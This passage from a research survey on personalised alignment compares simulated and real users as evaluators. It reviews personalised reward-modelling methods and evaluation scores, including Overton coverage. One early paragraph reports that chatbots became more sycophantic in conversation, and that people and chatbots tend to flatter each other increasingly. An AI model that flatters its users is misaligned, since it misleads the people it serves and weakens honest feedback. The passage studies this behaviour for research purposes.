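Some of the errors about individuals came from the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. With random ordering, each position should contain the top-ranked chatbot 25% of the time. Participants' rankings were close to this, at 23% to 29%. In the dynamic condition, GPT-4o ranked the first-listed chatbot best in 44.9% of rounds and the last-listed one in only 7.2%, despite an instruction not to let the order influence it. In the judgement condition, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%.

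Random ordering spreads this bias evenly over the four chatbots, so the bias doesn't skew the averages, but it can still affect individual verdicts. Researchers could improve those verdicts by showing GPT-4o the same conversations in four rotated orders, so that each chatbot appears once in every position, and averaging the ranks. This might raise tau, but it would take four times as many calls to GPT-4o.

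The simulated participants also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, British immigration, and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Conversations varied much less between simulated participants than between real ones, especially on emotional wellbeing. But these differences can't be the main reason for the poor individual verdicts. When GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message, tau remained at about 0.1 and the model still matched the participant's favourite in about 32% of rounds.

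Simulated users were also more sycophantic towards the chatbot than real participants. GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.18 for real participants, most of whom got the lowest possible score. Simulated users also repeated details from their profiles more often (3.62 against 1.36). Their polished messages scored 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28 for real participants' messages. GPT-5.4 graded the naturalness of simulated messages less consistently, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

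These differences made the chatbots' responses to simulated users more sycophantic, specific and opinionated than their responses to people. Kirk and colleagues also scored longer conversations turn by turn, using statistical models that accounted for the chatbot's previous score. The chatbot's next reply tended to become more sycophantic when a real participant became more sycophantic, but less so when a simulated user did. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users could therefore miss a tendency for the chatbot and its real users to flatter each other more and more.

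### How much can a profile reveal?

A better language model might still mispredict individual people's judgments if their profiles leave out relevant information. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave several models the profiles of real people and asked which of two responses each person had chosen. GPT-4 was right on 73% of pairs from PRISM and 64% of items from OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions.

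The profile may have contributed almost nothing to the PRISM result. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with every attribute removed except religion, GPT-4 was still right on 73% of pairs by their counts, probably because it was picking responses that most people would find better. On OpinionQA, the full profile raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, from 59% to 63% (both figures rounded).

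People recruited online did about as well as GPT-4 at guessing answers to 300 OpinionQA items from the profiles. The majority guess of three people was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4. Both probably did about as well as those profiles allow.

Dong and colleagues propose having the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and relying only on verdicts with high certainty. With a threshold of 80, GPT-4's accuracy rose to about 90% on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA, but this threshold kept only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the OpinionQA items.

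The rule can also keep pairs that are poor tests of personalisation. When GPT-4 saw only a person's religion, it was still highly certain about 92 PRISM pairs, compared with 120 when it saw the full profile, and it was right on 88% of the 92. The team attributes this to large differences in quality between the responses. Nearly everyone would agree on such pairs, so personalisation would add little on a test made up only of them. The rule made more sense on OpinionQA, where the number of highly certain verdicts fell from 480 to 10 when GPT-4 saw only religion.

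Some papers report much higher agreement because their task is easier. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with the majority verdict of human annotators 90% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.80). But the annotators were nine computer science graduate students choosing the better response for someone else from a written profile, so the figure has the same limitation as PERSONA's human check.

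### The case for simulated users

Kirk and colleagues tested a simple simulator, giving GPT-4o a person's profile and telling it to play that person. This is common practice but well short of the best available, and GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The team points to newer approaches, including HumanLM, which uses reinforcement learning to bring a simulated user's inner states and behaviour closer to those of real people. Another approach trains models to keep a persona consistent over a long conversation, though a consistent persona can still be inaccurate. Both approaches may well do better, but the experiment didn't include them.

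Simulated preferences can also be useful for training even if they don't reliably predict individuals' judgments. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on preferences generated by language models, then tested it with the 50 people mentioned earlier. Participants first chose between pairs of responses, and the trained model used those choices as examples when it answered new questions. When participants compared its answers with those of other models, it won 68% of comparisons against the original Llama and 72% against a model trained to imitate varied responses from the same synthetic data.

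This is good evidence that training on synthetic preferences can carry over to real people. The model adapted to choices participants had made themselves, so it did not have to infer their tastes from a demographic profile. Answers to the questions were also relatively easy to personalise, because Singh and colleagues deliberately chose subjects such as travel and avoided politics and values, where a person's opinions may be harder to infer from a few examples.

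It is less clear how much of the benefit came from personalisation. In the tests with simulated users, a model trained with IPO (a relative of direct preference optimisation), apparently without information about the user, beat the original Llama 72% of the time. The human study didn't include this model, but if real people would also prefer it to the original Llama, general preference training could account for much of the 68%.

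The simulated users also favoured the method more than real people did. With an LLM judge playing the users, the personalised model beat the original Llama 83% of the time, or 90% if it first wrote a description of the user. With real users, the figure was 68%. The users and questions weren't matched, so the comparison isn't controlled, but both groups preferred the personalised model, and the simulation probably exaggerated the margin. One likely reason is that the team refined its personas until their choices were stable, which would make the personas easier to predict than real people.

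### Which comparisons can a simulator decide?

Simulated users with opposed tastes, such as those in P-SOUPS, can show whether a method works at all. They don't need to be realistic for this purpose.

The evidence supports using a simulator to find large differences in chatbots' average quality as real people would judge it. In all three of Kirk and colleagues' simulated conditions, both fine-tuned models ranked above the generic and prompted ones, as they had with real participants, who preferred the fine-tuned models in 58% to 65% of those comparisons. But one condition reversed the order of the generic and prompted models, between which participants had split 57% to 43%. A simulated win rate of 55% is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the same chatbot, even if it comes from thousands of verdicts, because more verdicts reduce random error but not any systematic difference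 between simulated and real users.

Researchers shouldn't use a simulator like this one to choose between a per-user model and a pooled model. The average difference between the two may be tiny, and the per-user model is meant to fit individuals whom the simulator often misjudges. Suppose GPT-4o is told that a participant is a retired teacher and predicts that she likes long explanations, when her ratings show that she prefers short ones. A per-user model that has learned her real preference will then score lower than one that makes the same mistake as GPT-4o.

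Tests of how a relationship between user and chatbot develops also need real people, because some effects ran in the wrong direction in the simulated conversations. Tests of emotional support need them too, because simulated users differed from one another far less than real users did, and a mistake there could do more harm.

Better simulators may change this, and researchers can test them on the paired human and simulated data that Kirk and colleagues released. For its judgments of those four chatbots to support claims about individuals, a simulator would need a tau clearly above 0.18, because predicting the population's average ranking for every person already achieves 0.18.

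## What does each method assume about the preference data?

All the methods in this field learn from preference pairs, but most also need other data. The most common is a user ID that links each person's choices. This can be a random number. Some methods also need a written profile, or several people's judgments of the same responses, and a testbed that lacks this data can't run those methods properly.

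### One reward model per user

The most direct approach fits a separate reward model r_u to each user's own choices:

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r_u(A) − r_u(B))

This approach makes no assumption about how users resemble one another, so it can't use what it learns about one person to predict another's preferences, and it would have to learn each new user's preferences from scratch. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a reward model typically needs thousands of preference pairs, whereas the median PRISM participant made 19 choices.

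Other early methods fixed a few dimensions in advance, such as length and friendliness, trained a model for each, and blended the models to suit the user. Jang and colleagues did this with P-SOUPS. This approach takes much less data per user, but it can capture only the differences between users that the designers thought of. Most later methods try to find the dimensions in the data.

### A learned code for each user

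P-RLHF trains one language model for everyone and gives it an embedding for each user, a short series of vectors that the system places in front of the prompt as if they were extra words. Kirk and colleagues used ten vectors per user with Llama 3.1 8B, which represents each word fragment by 4,096 numbers, so each embedding had 40,960 numbers. If the user has a written profile, the system can also put that text in front of the prompt.

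Li and colleagues offer two ways of relating users to one another. The individualised version represents each user as a generic embedding plus a personal offset, e_u = e₀ + o_u. The cluster version represents each user as a weighted mix of K shared embeddings. For 1,500 users and embeddings of the size above, the individualised version needs about 61 million numbers for the offsets, while the cluster version with K = 10 needs about 425,000 for the shared embeddings and the users' weights.

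The training procedure, P-DPO, extends direct preference optimisation. Write L(e) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair when the model receives embedding e. The loss for a pair judged by user u is then:

α · L(e_u) + (1 − α) · L(e₀)

Every pair therefore trains the model twice, once with the user's embedding and once with the generic one. For the 100 people who split 60 to 40 between A and B, the first term trains the model to answer B when given the embedding of someone in the minority. The second trains it to give the pooled answer, mostly A, when given the generic embedding.

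The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of these two objectives. If α is 0, the personal offsets never affect the loss, so they aren't trained and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. If α is 1, the model is never trained to answer with the generic embedding alone, so unknown users may get poor answers. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in experiments on Reddit summaries and P-SOUPS. A large enough model can fully learn both objectives, so this setting doesn't make the answers half personalised.

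P-RLHF represents a new user with the generic embedding, plus their profile text if they have any. It has no step for learning a new user's embedding from a few choices, so it is best suited to people already in the training data, like the returning participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

### A code inferred from past choices

VPL also gives each user a code, but it works the code out from the user's choices instead of storing it. A network called an encoder reads several pairs that one person has judged and produces a probability distribution q over a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then takes z as an input:

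P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

z is a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. Training adjusts both networks to maximise:

average of log P(choice | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from a fixed standard distribution p. This second term encourages the codes to fill a continuous region, so that the reward model gives sensible scores for users whose codes fall between those of users in the training data.

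A new user needs no further training, because the encoder takes their choices as input. A wide q means high uncertainty about the user, and Poddar and colleagues use this to decide what to ask next. They say the only requirement beyond those of ordinary training is several pairs from the same annotator. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that VPL's encoder also needs a fixed number of pairs, so it can't readily use three answers from one user and thirty from another.

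VPL can also stop using z and learn a single reward for everyone, a failure known as posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens when preference data are sparse and the reward network is very flexible.

The model is more likely to ignore the code z when data are sparse. Suppose the population divides 60–40 into two groups that disagree on one pair in ten, and a pooled model predicts the other nine perfectly. Knowing the user's group reduces the prediction loss by 0.67 on each disputed pair, or 0.067 per pair on average. Recording the group in z adds at least 0.67 to the penalty. If the penalty applies in full and the model uses each code to predict fewer than ten choices, it does better by ignoring z. Developers can reduce the penalty's weight, but the penalty then does less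 to organise the codes.

Kim and Kim's remedy is to create, for each annotator, a fictitious partner who makes the opposite choices, and to use the mirror-image relation between the two to guide the encoder. An encoder that ignored the choices would give the annotator and the partner the same code.

### Shared features, personal weights

LoRe and PReF assume that everyone judges responses on the same few features and that people differ only in the weight they give to each. This is called a low-rank model:

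r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is a list of feature scores from a shared network, and w_u is the list of user u's weights. The dot means multiplying each feature score by its weight and adding the results.

This example has two features, detail and warmth. User 1 weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and user 2 weights them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 |
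|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The two users rank the same responses in opposite orders. Under the Bradley-Terry model, user 1 picks A over C 77% of the time and user 2 does so 23% of the time. A single model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would score all three responses at 2.0, so it could not rank them.

Both methods learn the features and the training users' weights together. For a new user, they keep φ fixed and fit only the weights (two numbers in this example), so a handful of answers can be enough. More features describe tastes more finely but need more answers from each user, and Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features on their simulated PRISM participants.

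Bose and colleagues require LoRe's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, as PersonalLLM does for its simulated users. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent a user who dislikes warmth. LoRe can represent that user only if it learns a separate feature that rewards coldness.

The features are not unique. In the example, replacing detail and warmth with their sum and difference, and changing user 1's weights to 0.5 and 0.3, would give response A a score of 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6, as before. Every other score would also stay the same. No amount of preference data can therefore identify which pair of features is the real one, so a testbed with simulated users should check a method's predictions, not whether it recovers the original weights. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large user weights to PReF's training, partly because this freedom otherwise lets the weights or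 features grow very large.

PReF needs users to judge the same pairs because its training starts by extracting the main patterns from the grid of users and pairs, using singular value decomposition (a standard way of approximating a table by a few patterns). It then refines the patterns by fitting the observed choices. LoRe's training doesn't include this decomposition. It can learn from users who judged different pairs because its network takes the text as input and gives similar responses similar scores. Shared pairs would still help LoRe separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

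PReF also assumes that it can choose which responses a new user compares. After each answer, it looks for the pair for which its estimate of the user's weights is least certain, and it generates both responses for this purpose. If the answers so far have revealed much about the user's preference for detail and little about warmth, the next pair will differ mainly in warmth. PReF loses the advantage of choosing pairs this way if a testbed offers only a few stored pairs, chosen at random, so the testbed needs either a large pool of candidate pairs or an evaluator that can judge new ones.

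### Ideal points

In the low-rank example, someone who likes warmth always prefers more of it. PAL instead gives each user an ideal point, a location in the space of possible responses, and assumes that the user prefers whichever response is closer to it. A user whose ideal warmth is 5 would rank responses with warmth of 2, 5 and 9 in the order 5, 2, 9. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that such models are long established in political science and psychometrics.

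In symbols, a user with ideal point a_u chooses between A and B with probability:

P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(B) − f(a_u)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_u)‖²)

f is a learned transformation that makes distances match people's judgements, and h is a function that turns the difference into a probability, such as σ. PAL assumes that each ideal point is a mix of K prototypes, a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If two prototypes have warmth of 2 and 8, a user who gives them equal weight has an ideal of 5, and nobody can have an ideal of 10. For a new user, Chen and colleagues keep the transformation and prototypes fixed and fit only the weights. Someone who has made no choices yet can get the average of the training users' weights.

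In the paper's model A, a user's ideal point is the same for every prompt. In model B, it depends on the prompt, so a user can want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine. Model B also measures closeness by angle instead of distance.

These models are closer to LoRe than they look. Bose and colleagues show that model B is a special case of the low-rank formula. Expanding the square gives a similar result for model A:

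−‖f(y) − f(a_u)‖² = 2f(a_u) · f(y) − ‖f(y)‖² − ‖f(a_u)‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when the user compares two of them. The other terms form a weighted sum of features plus one extra feature, ‖f(y)‖², to which every user gives the same weight. A difference in accuracy between PAL and LoRe may therefore come from the restrictions on the weights, the size of the networks or the training, more than from the ideal point.

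### When users are too alike

A method with shared features can learn a feature only if users' choices depend on it. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when a population varies enough for this, using the low-rank model. The condition is that users' weights must together cover every direction in feature space that could change somebody's best response. A simpler test is sufficient. Take the matrix

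G = average over users of w_u w_uᵀ

and check that it has full rank, which means that no direction gets zero weight from every user.

In the earlier example, with one user at (0.8, 0.2) and another at (0.2, 0.8), G has eigenvalues of 0.50 and 0.18. Both are above zero, so the population passes. If every user has weights of (0.5, 0.5), the eigenvalues are 0.50 and 0, and the population fails. The choices then depend only on the sum of detail and warmth, so nothing in the data separates the two.

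Kang measures success by regret, the value a user loses when the system recommends something other than that user's best response. When the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that fits all past choices and favours the responses it currently scores highest keeps its total regret below a fixed ceiling, however long it runs. If it learns from previously recorded choices instead, its expected regret shrinks exponentially as the number of choices grows. Kang also states that without enough diversity, the total regret of every online learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

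The converse is less secure than the positive result. Kang assumes that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin under every set of features and weights that the learner considers. Two explanations that give nearly the same scores to every user must then recommend the same responses. Combined with Kang's other assumptions, this appears to rule out the populations that the converse describes. Diversity is also not among the stated conditions of the guarantee for recorded choices. The simulations cover only populations that pass the test, so they don't help settle the matter.

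There is also an intuitive reason for doubt, since a system that can't distinguish detail from warmth will still serve current users well if none of them distinguishes the two either.

A new user with weights of (0.8, 0.2) prefers A to B and B to C, but a model trained on the uniform population has learned only a sum on which all three responses tie. Fitting this person's weights can't help, because the model has no separate features to weight. Thousands more ratings from the existing users wouldn't help either, because the training population needs people whose weights differ from one another.

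The number of users is therefore a poor guide to a testbed's diversity. A population can't reveal more independent features than it has users, and it may reveal far fewer. If opposed users in P-SOUPS have opposite weights, w and −w, both contribute the same matrix to G, so the six users reveal at most three directions. Shenfeld and colleagues' Attributes data have 84 users, but each has two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, so by the same reasoning they reveal at most seven directions. A direction on which few users differ may pass the test and still need a lot of data.

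Designers can calculate G directly when they set the users' weights themselves, as in PersonalLLM. For other populations, they can count how many patterns stand out from the noise in the grid of users and shared pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for their simulated PRISM participants and found a bend in the curve at about six features, the number their accuracy results had also suggested. If only one pattern stands out, a result showing no benefit from personalisation is poor evidence against the method. Chen and colleagues see a similar problem in existing datasets whose annotators followed rigid instructions.

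### Learning from examples

Group preference optimisation (GPO) has no explicit formula for how users differ. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many small prediction problems. In each one, the network sees some preferences from one group and has to predict the same group's other preferences:

maximise the average of log P(the group's other preferences | its example preferences)

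This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn from a few examples. At test time, the network takes examples from a new group as input and makes predictions without further training. A group can be a single user, as it was when Ryan and colleagues applied the method to chatbot preferences.

GPO assumes that new users resemble the training users in how their examples relate to their other choices, so the number of users matters as well as the number of pairs. Ten thousand pairs from six users cover only six people, and the network may learn to recognise those six. FSPO, by Singh and colleagues, applies the same idea to a language model, which reads the user's past choices in its prompt and writes a response.

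### A written description of the user

SynthesizeMe stores what it learns about a user as text. It splits the user's known choices into a training set and a validation set, then works in three steps.

1. A language model sees a pair from the training part, guesses which response the user preferred, and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the checking part.
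2. The language model turns those explanations into a persona, such as a person who values direct answers and dislikes moralising.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model repeats the guessing, and the system picks the past choices that are most useful as examples, again after ten trials.

An LLM judge then receives the persona and the examples whenever it predicts that user's choice. The method needs no profile, and it works with commercial models because it doesn't need access to a model's weights. Users could also read their persona and correct it.

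Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe for users with 5 to 15 known preference pairs. With so few, a wrong explanation can easily pass the check. If the check uses three choices, a set of explanations that predicts no better than a coin toss has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. In ten independent trials, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 74%. A correct prediction can also rest on the wrong explanation. If the preferred response was both shorter and warmer, the user may have wanted either quality, a problem that Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. More choices would help, particularly between responses that differ in only one respect.

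### Preferences without identities

Some methods learn from choices that carry no user labels. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, replaces each response's single score with a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time, but if A's rises to 3, A wins only 63% of the time. A wide distribution is a sign that something absent from the data, such as who was judging, affects how people value the response. In the college-admissions example, developers who see one might look again at answers that omit the Pell Grant.

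DPL can't identify which users would object, as Poddar and colleagues point out in contrasting DPL with VPL. The width of its predicted score distribution also doesn't show whether users are wavering or firmly disagree.

Halpern and colleagues' calibrated ensembles use several reward models with weights that add up to 1. For each pair of responses, A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher should equal the share of people who prefer A. The data must therefore include several people's verdicts on each pair, or some other estimate of that share, but it doesn't have to show who gave which verdict.

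The models in such an ensemble don't correspond to particular users. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D. Two ensembles that imply very different populations would both be perfectly calibrated. In the first, models with 60% of the weight rank A above B and C above D, and the rest rank B above A and D above C. In the second, 20% of the weight is on models that favor A and C, 40% on models that favor A and D, and 40% on models that favor B and C.

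Kalra and colleagues combine anonymous training data with personalisation in a method called P3L. It works in four steps.

1. An encoder learns to represent each option as a vector, without using any preferences.
2. For every recorded choice, the system subtracts the rejected option's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary.
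3. The system keeps each direction w_i together with its opposite, because some people may want more of what another person wants less of.
4. A new user judges some pairs. Each direction gets a weight proportional to e^(m_i), where m_i is the average log-probability that the direction assigns to the user's choices. The weighted sum of the directions gives the user's reward.

If a direction scores the user's choice 3 points higher than the other option on every pair, it gets about 20 times the weight of its opposite. The formula averages over the user's answers, so fifty such answers produce the same weights as five.

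This is consistent with Saravanan and colleagues' proof that anonymous choices can't separate lasting disagreement from wavering. The second step can't separate them either, because the differences vary along the same direction whether half the population always wants more detail or everyone decides at random whether they want it. The new user's own answers resolve the ambiguity for that user, because someone who chooses at random will give a direction and its opposite similar weights, which cancel.

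The evidence for P3L so far comes from simulated control tasks, such as highway driving and moving a robot arm. Its encoder learned from the movements in those tasks, so the method may behave differently on written responses. The most similar methods for language models are decomposed reward models, which Kalra and colleagues credit with the idea of preference directions, and HyRe, which also trains on pooled preferences and identifies the user afterwards.

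### Protecting the worst-off group

Li and colleagues prove that a pooled model's predicted probabilities are further from a minority's true preferences than from a majority's, and that the gap for the minority widens as the majority grows. In the 60–40 split, the pooled prediction of 60% is 40 points from the majority's 100% and 60 points from the minority's 0%. In a 90–10 split, the distances are 10 and 90 points.

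MaxMin-RLHF addresses this without personalising anything. It trains one chatbot π to make the worst-served group as well off as possible:

maximise over π the smallest, over groups g, of the average reward r_g(x, y)

Suppose each person values their favourite response at 10 and the other at 0. A chatbot that always answers A gives the majority 10 and the minority 0. Under this objective, it should answer A and B equally often, which gives each group 5 on average. If it can also offer the compromise C, which everyone values at 9, it should always answer C.

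The method needs group labels, or enough choices linked to each user to sort users into groups. It also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, which preference pairs don't provide. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the group's predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as the worst off. Researchers therefore have to choose a common scale, and a testbed should state which one it uses.

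### What each method needs

In the table, "linked choices" means the data show which choices came from the same person. "Shared items" means several people judged the same responses.

| Method | Linked choices | Preferences per user | Profile text | Group labels | Shared items | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model per user | Yes | Typically thousands | No | No | No | Nothing until they supply as many |
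| P-RLHF | Yes | Several | Optional | No | No | The generic model, plus their profile if they have one |
| VPL | Yes | A fixed number, to infer the code | No | No | No | A code inferred from their choices |
| LoRe | Yes | A few | No | No | Helpful | Weights fitted to their choices |
| PReF | Yes | 10 to 20 from a new user | No | No | Yes | Weights fitted to answers to chosen questions |
| PAL | Yes | A few | No | No | Helpful | Fitted weights, or the average user's |
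| GPO | Yes, by user or group | A few examples | No | Yes, unless each user is a group | No | Predictions from their examples |
| SynthesizeMe | Yes | 5 to 15 | No | No | No | A persona written from their choices |
| DPL | No | One is enough | No | No | Helpful | The same scores as everyone else |
| Calibrated ensemble | No | One is enough | No | No | Yes, or estimated shares | The same ensemble as everyone else |
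| P3L | Only for the new user | One in training, a few from a new user | No | No | No | Weights fitted to their choices |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Yes, unless groups are known | Enough to identify the group | No | Yes, or inferred | No | The same chatbot as everyone else |

A dataset can favour a method by containing the data that method needs. PERSONA's detailed profiles and many pairs per user suit P-RLHF, but it lacks shared pairs, so PReF and calibrated ensembles can't use its stored labels as intended. If Shenfeld and colleagues had run PReF on PRISM's original choices, which also lack shared pairs, a poor result would have reflected the missing overlap as much as the method.

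Simulated populations can favour a method more subtly, by having preferences of the form the method assumes. LoRe with ten features could in principle describe every PersonalLLM user exactly, but real people may not fit its formula at all. A population of users with ideal points would give PAL a similar advantage, and one defined by a few easily described traits would suit SynthesizeMe. Running the same methods on populations built in different ways would show how much their ranking depends on the match between method and population.

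Several methods in the table have different aims, so they aren't rivals. Li and colleagues distinguish their own work in this way from methods that try to reduce differences in quality between groups. In the split population of 100 people, a perfect personalised model answers A to 60 people and B to the other 40. A perfect max-min chatbot gives everyone A half the time. A calibrated ensemble puts 60% of its weight on models that prefer A, and DPL should report widely spread scores. If the methods are judged only by how many individual choices they predict, the last three can't beat a pooled model's 60%, even when they work as intended.

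## Which score should decide between methods?

The ranking of two methods can change with the score used, even if their predictions stay the same. Suppose 80% of a testbed's users belong to a majority with similar tastes and 20% to a minority, and every user judges the same number of test pairs. Method X correctly predicts 80% of the majority's choices and 40% of the minority's. Method Y correctly predicts 72% of the majority's choices and 66% of the minority's.

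| Score | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users (0.8 × majority + 0.2 × minority) | 72.0% | 70.8% | X |
| Average over groups (0.5 × majority + 0.5 × minority) | 60% | 69% | Y |
| Worst-off group | 40% | 66% | Y |

A coin toss would predict 50% of the minority's choices, so X does worse than chance for them, probably because it predicts that they will choose what the majority chooses.

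Each score contains a value judgement. The average over users lets a gain for one person make up for an equal loss to another. Moving from Y to X gains 8 points for each majority user and loses 26 for each minority user, but X still has the higher average because the majority is four times as large. The average over groups gives each minority user four times the weight of a majority user. The worst-off score, which follows the same principle as MaxMin-RLHF, depends only on the worse-served group, so a method that predicted 66% of each user's choices would tie with Y.

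The average over users depends on the mix of users in the testbed. X leads only if the majority makes up more than 76.5% of users, so Y would lead in a testbed with the same two groups in a 75–25 ratio. Averaging over pairs instead gives more weight to users who judge more pairs, which can also change which method leads. If each minority user had judged twice as many pairs as each majority user, the minority would supply a third of the data, and Y would lead by 70.0% to 66.7%.

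The worst-off score depends on how researchers divide users into groups. Suppose the minority consists of two equal halves, and Y predicts 96% of the choices in one half and 36% in the other, while X predicts 40% in both. Y's average for the minority is still 66%, but if each half counts as its own group, the worst-off score is 40% for X and 36% for Y. If a testbed publishes each method's accuracy for every user, later readers can group the users differently. Researchers should still name the deciding score before they see the results, or they can pick whichever one favours their method.

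### Matching proportions

Accuracy per user suits personalisation, and also steerable pluralism when the perspective to follow is the user's own. Distributional pluralism needs a score for the distance between predicted and actual proportions. Halpern and colleagues use the average over pairs of responses of

(p̂ − p)²

where p is the share of people who prefer the first response and p̂ is the total weight of the reward models in the ensemble that score it higher. For the earlier 100 people who split 60 to 40, an ensemble with 60% of its weight on models that prefer A has an error of zero. A single reward model can only put p̂ at 0 or 1, so its lowest possible error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

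Scoring by accuracy per user reverses this result. A model drawn at random from the ensemble for each person is right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the single model.

Halpern and colleagues chose squared error because it makes the mathematics easier, and they mention absolute error as an alternative. The choice of error can change which method scores better. One method might be exactly right on three pairs in four and off by 0.40 on the fourth, while another is off by 0.15 on every pair. The first has the lower average absolute error (0.10 against 0.15), but the second has the lower average squared error (0.0225 against 0.04).

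The number of raters also affects the score. If a testbed estimates p from n people per pair, the expected squared error rises by p(1 − p)/n, even for a perfect method. When p is 0.6, this adds 0.08 with three raters and 0.024 with ten. The increase is the same for every method tested on the same data, but it makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. The score also measures only how reward models rank stored responses. A chatbot trained on a well-calibrated ensemble could still write responses in quite different proportions.

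### Covering viewpoints

Overton pluralism needs a score for how many reasonable viewpoints an answer presents. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, define one and test it on people in a benchmark called OvertonBench. For each question,

coverage = viewpoints that the answer represents / all viewpoints found among the participants

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

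The team recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, of which 45 come from PRISM and 15 from Model Slant, an earlier study of political bias in language models. Each participant answered three questions, and for each one they did three things:

1. They wrote down their own view.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented that view.
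3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and the team treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. For example, the team found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would have an unweighted coverage of 2/6 = 0.33 and a weighted coverage of 0.66. The unweighted score increases with the number of viewpoints covered, however few people hold them, while the weighted score increases with the number of people who feel represented.

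The eight models, all now old, had unweighted scores ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3 after adjustment for question difficulty. Their adjusted weighted scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.53, with the same two models lowest and highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers represented it would raise the unweighted score to only 0.69. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

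DeepSeek R1 came second on the unweighted score and seventh on the weighted one. Neither score differed significantly from the average, so much of that fall could be chance. The choice of questions had a clearer effect. On the unweighted score, o4-mini was best on the Model Slant questions and second to last on the PRISM questions, while DeepSeek V3 was worst on the Model Slant questions and best on the PRISM ones. All four results differed significantly from the average.

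### How reliable is the coverage score?

Each question had only about 60 participants, whom the algorithm divided into seven to ten groups on average, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them was held by about three people. If half the people with a certain view would rate an answer 5 and the other half 2, the true average is 3.5. A random group of three would still average at least 4 half the time, but a group of 36 would do so only about 3% of the time. Luck can therefore make a small group count as covered much more often than a large one. This might help explain why the models so often seemed to miss the majority's view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest instead that ratings in large groups may be noisier, but averaging over more people usually reduces noise.

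The team also tested whether an LLM judge could replace the participants when a new model comes out. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question, then predicted their rating of the new model's answer. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings. With this design, a testbed can reuse the original participants' ratings to help evaluate models that did not exist when they took part.

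Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores on the 15 Model Slant questions, but they replaced the ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking still came from people. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first. A team using this judge to compare several new models would have no human scores to include in the ranking, so it should probably expect a correlation closer to 0.26.

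Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can appear more pluralistic just by producing more views, including unsupported ones, so they recommend checking validity along with coverage. A simple check is the share of an answer's viewpoints that appear in the reference set. An answer that presents all six reference views on gun control and four that nobody holds has a coverage of 1.0, but only 60% of its viewpoints are valid. Wu and Bodhwani add that the reference set depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. OvertonBench counts every group of like-minded participants as a viewpoint and does not separately check that the view is reasonable.

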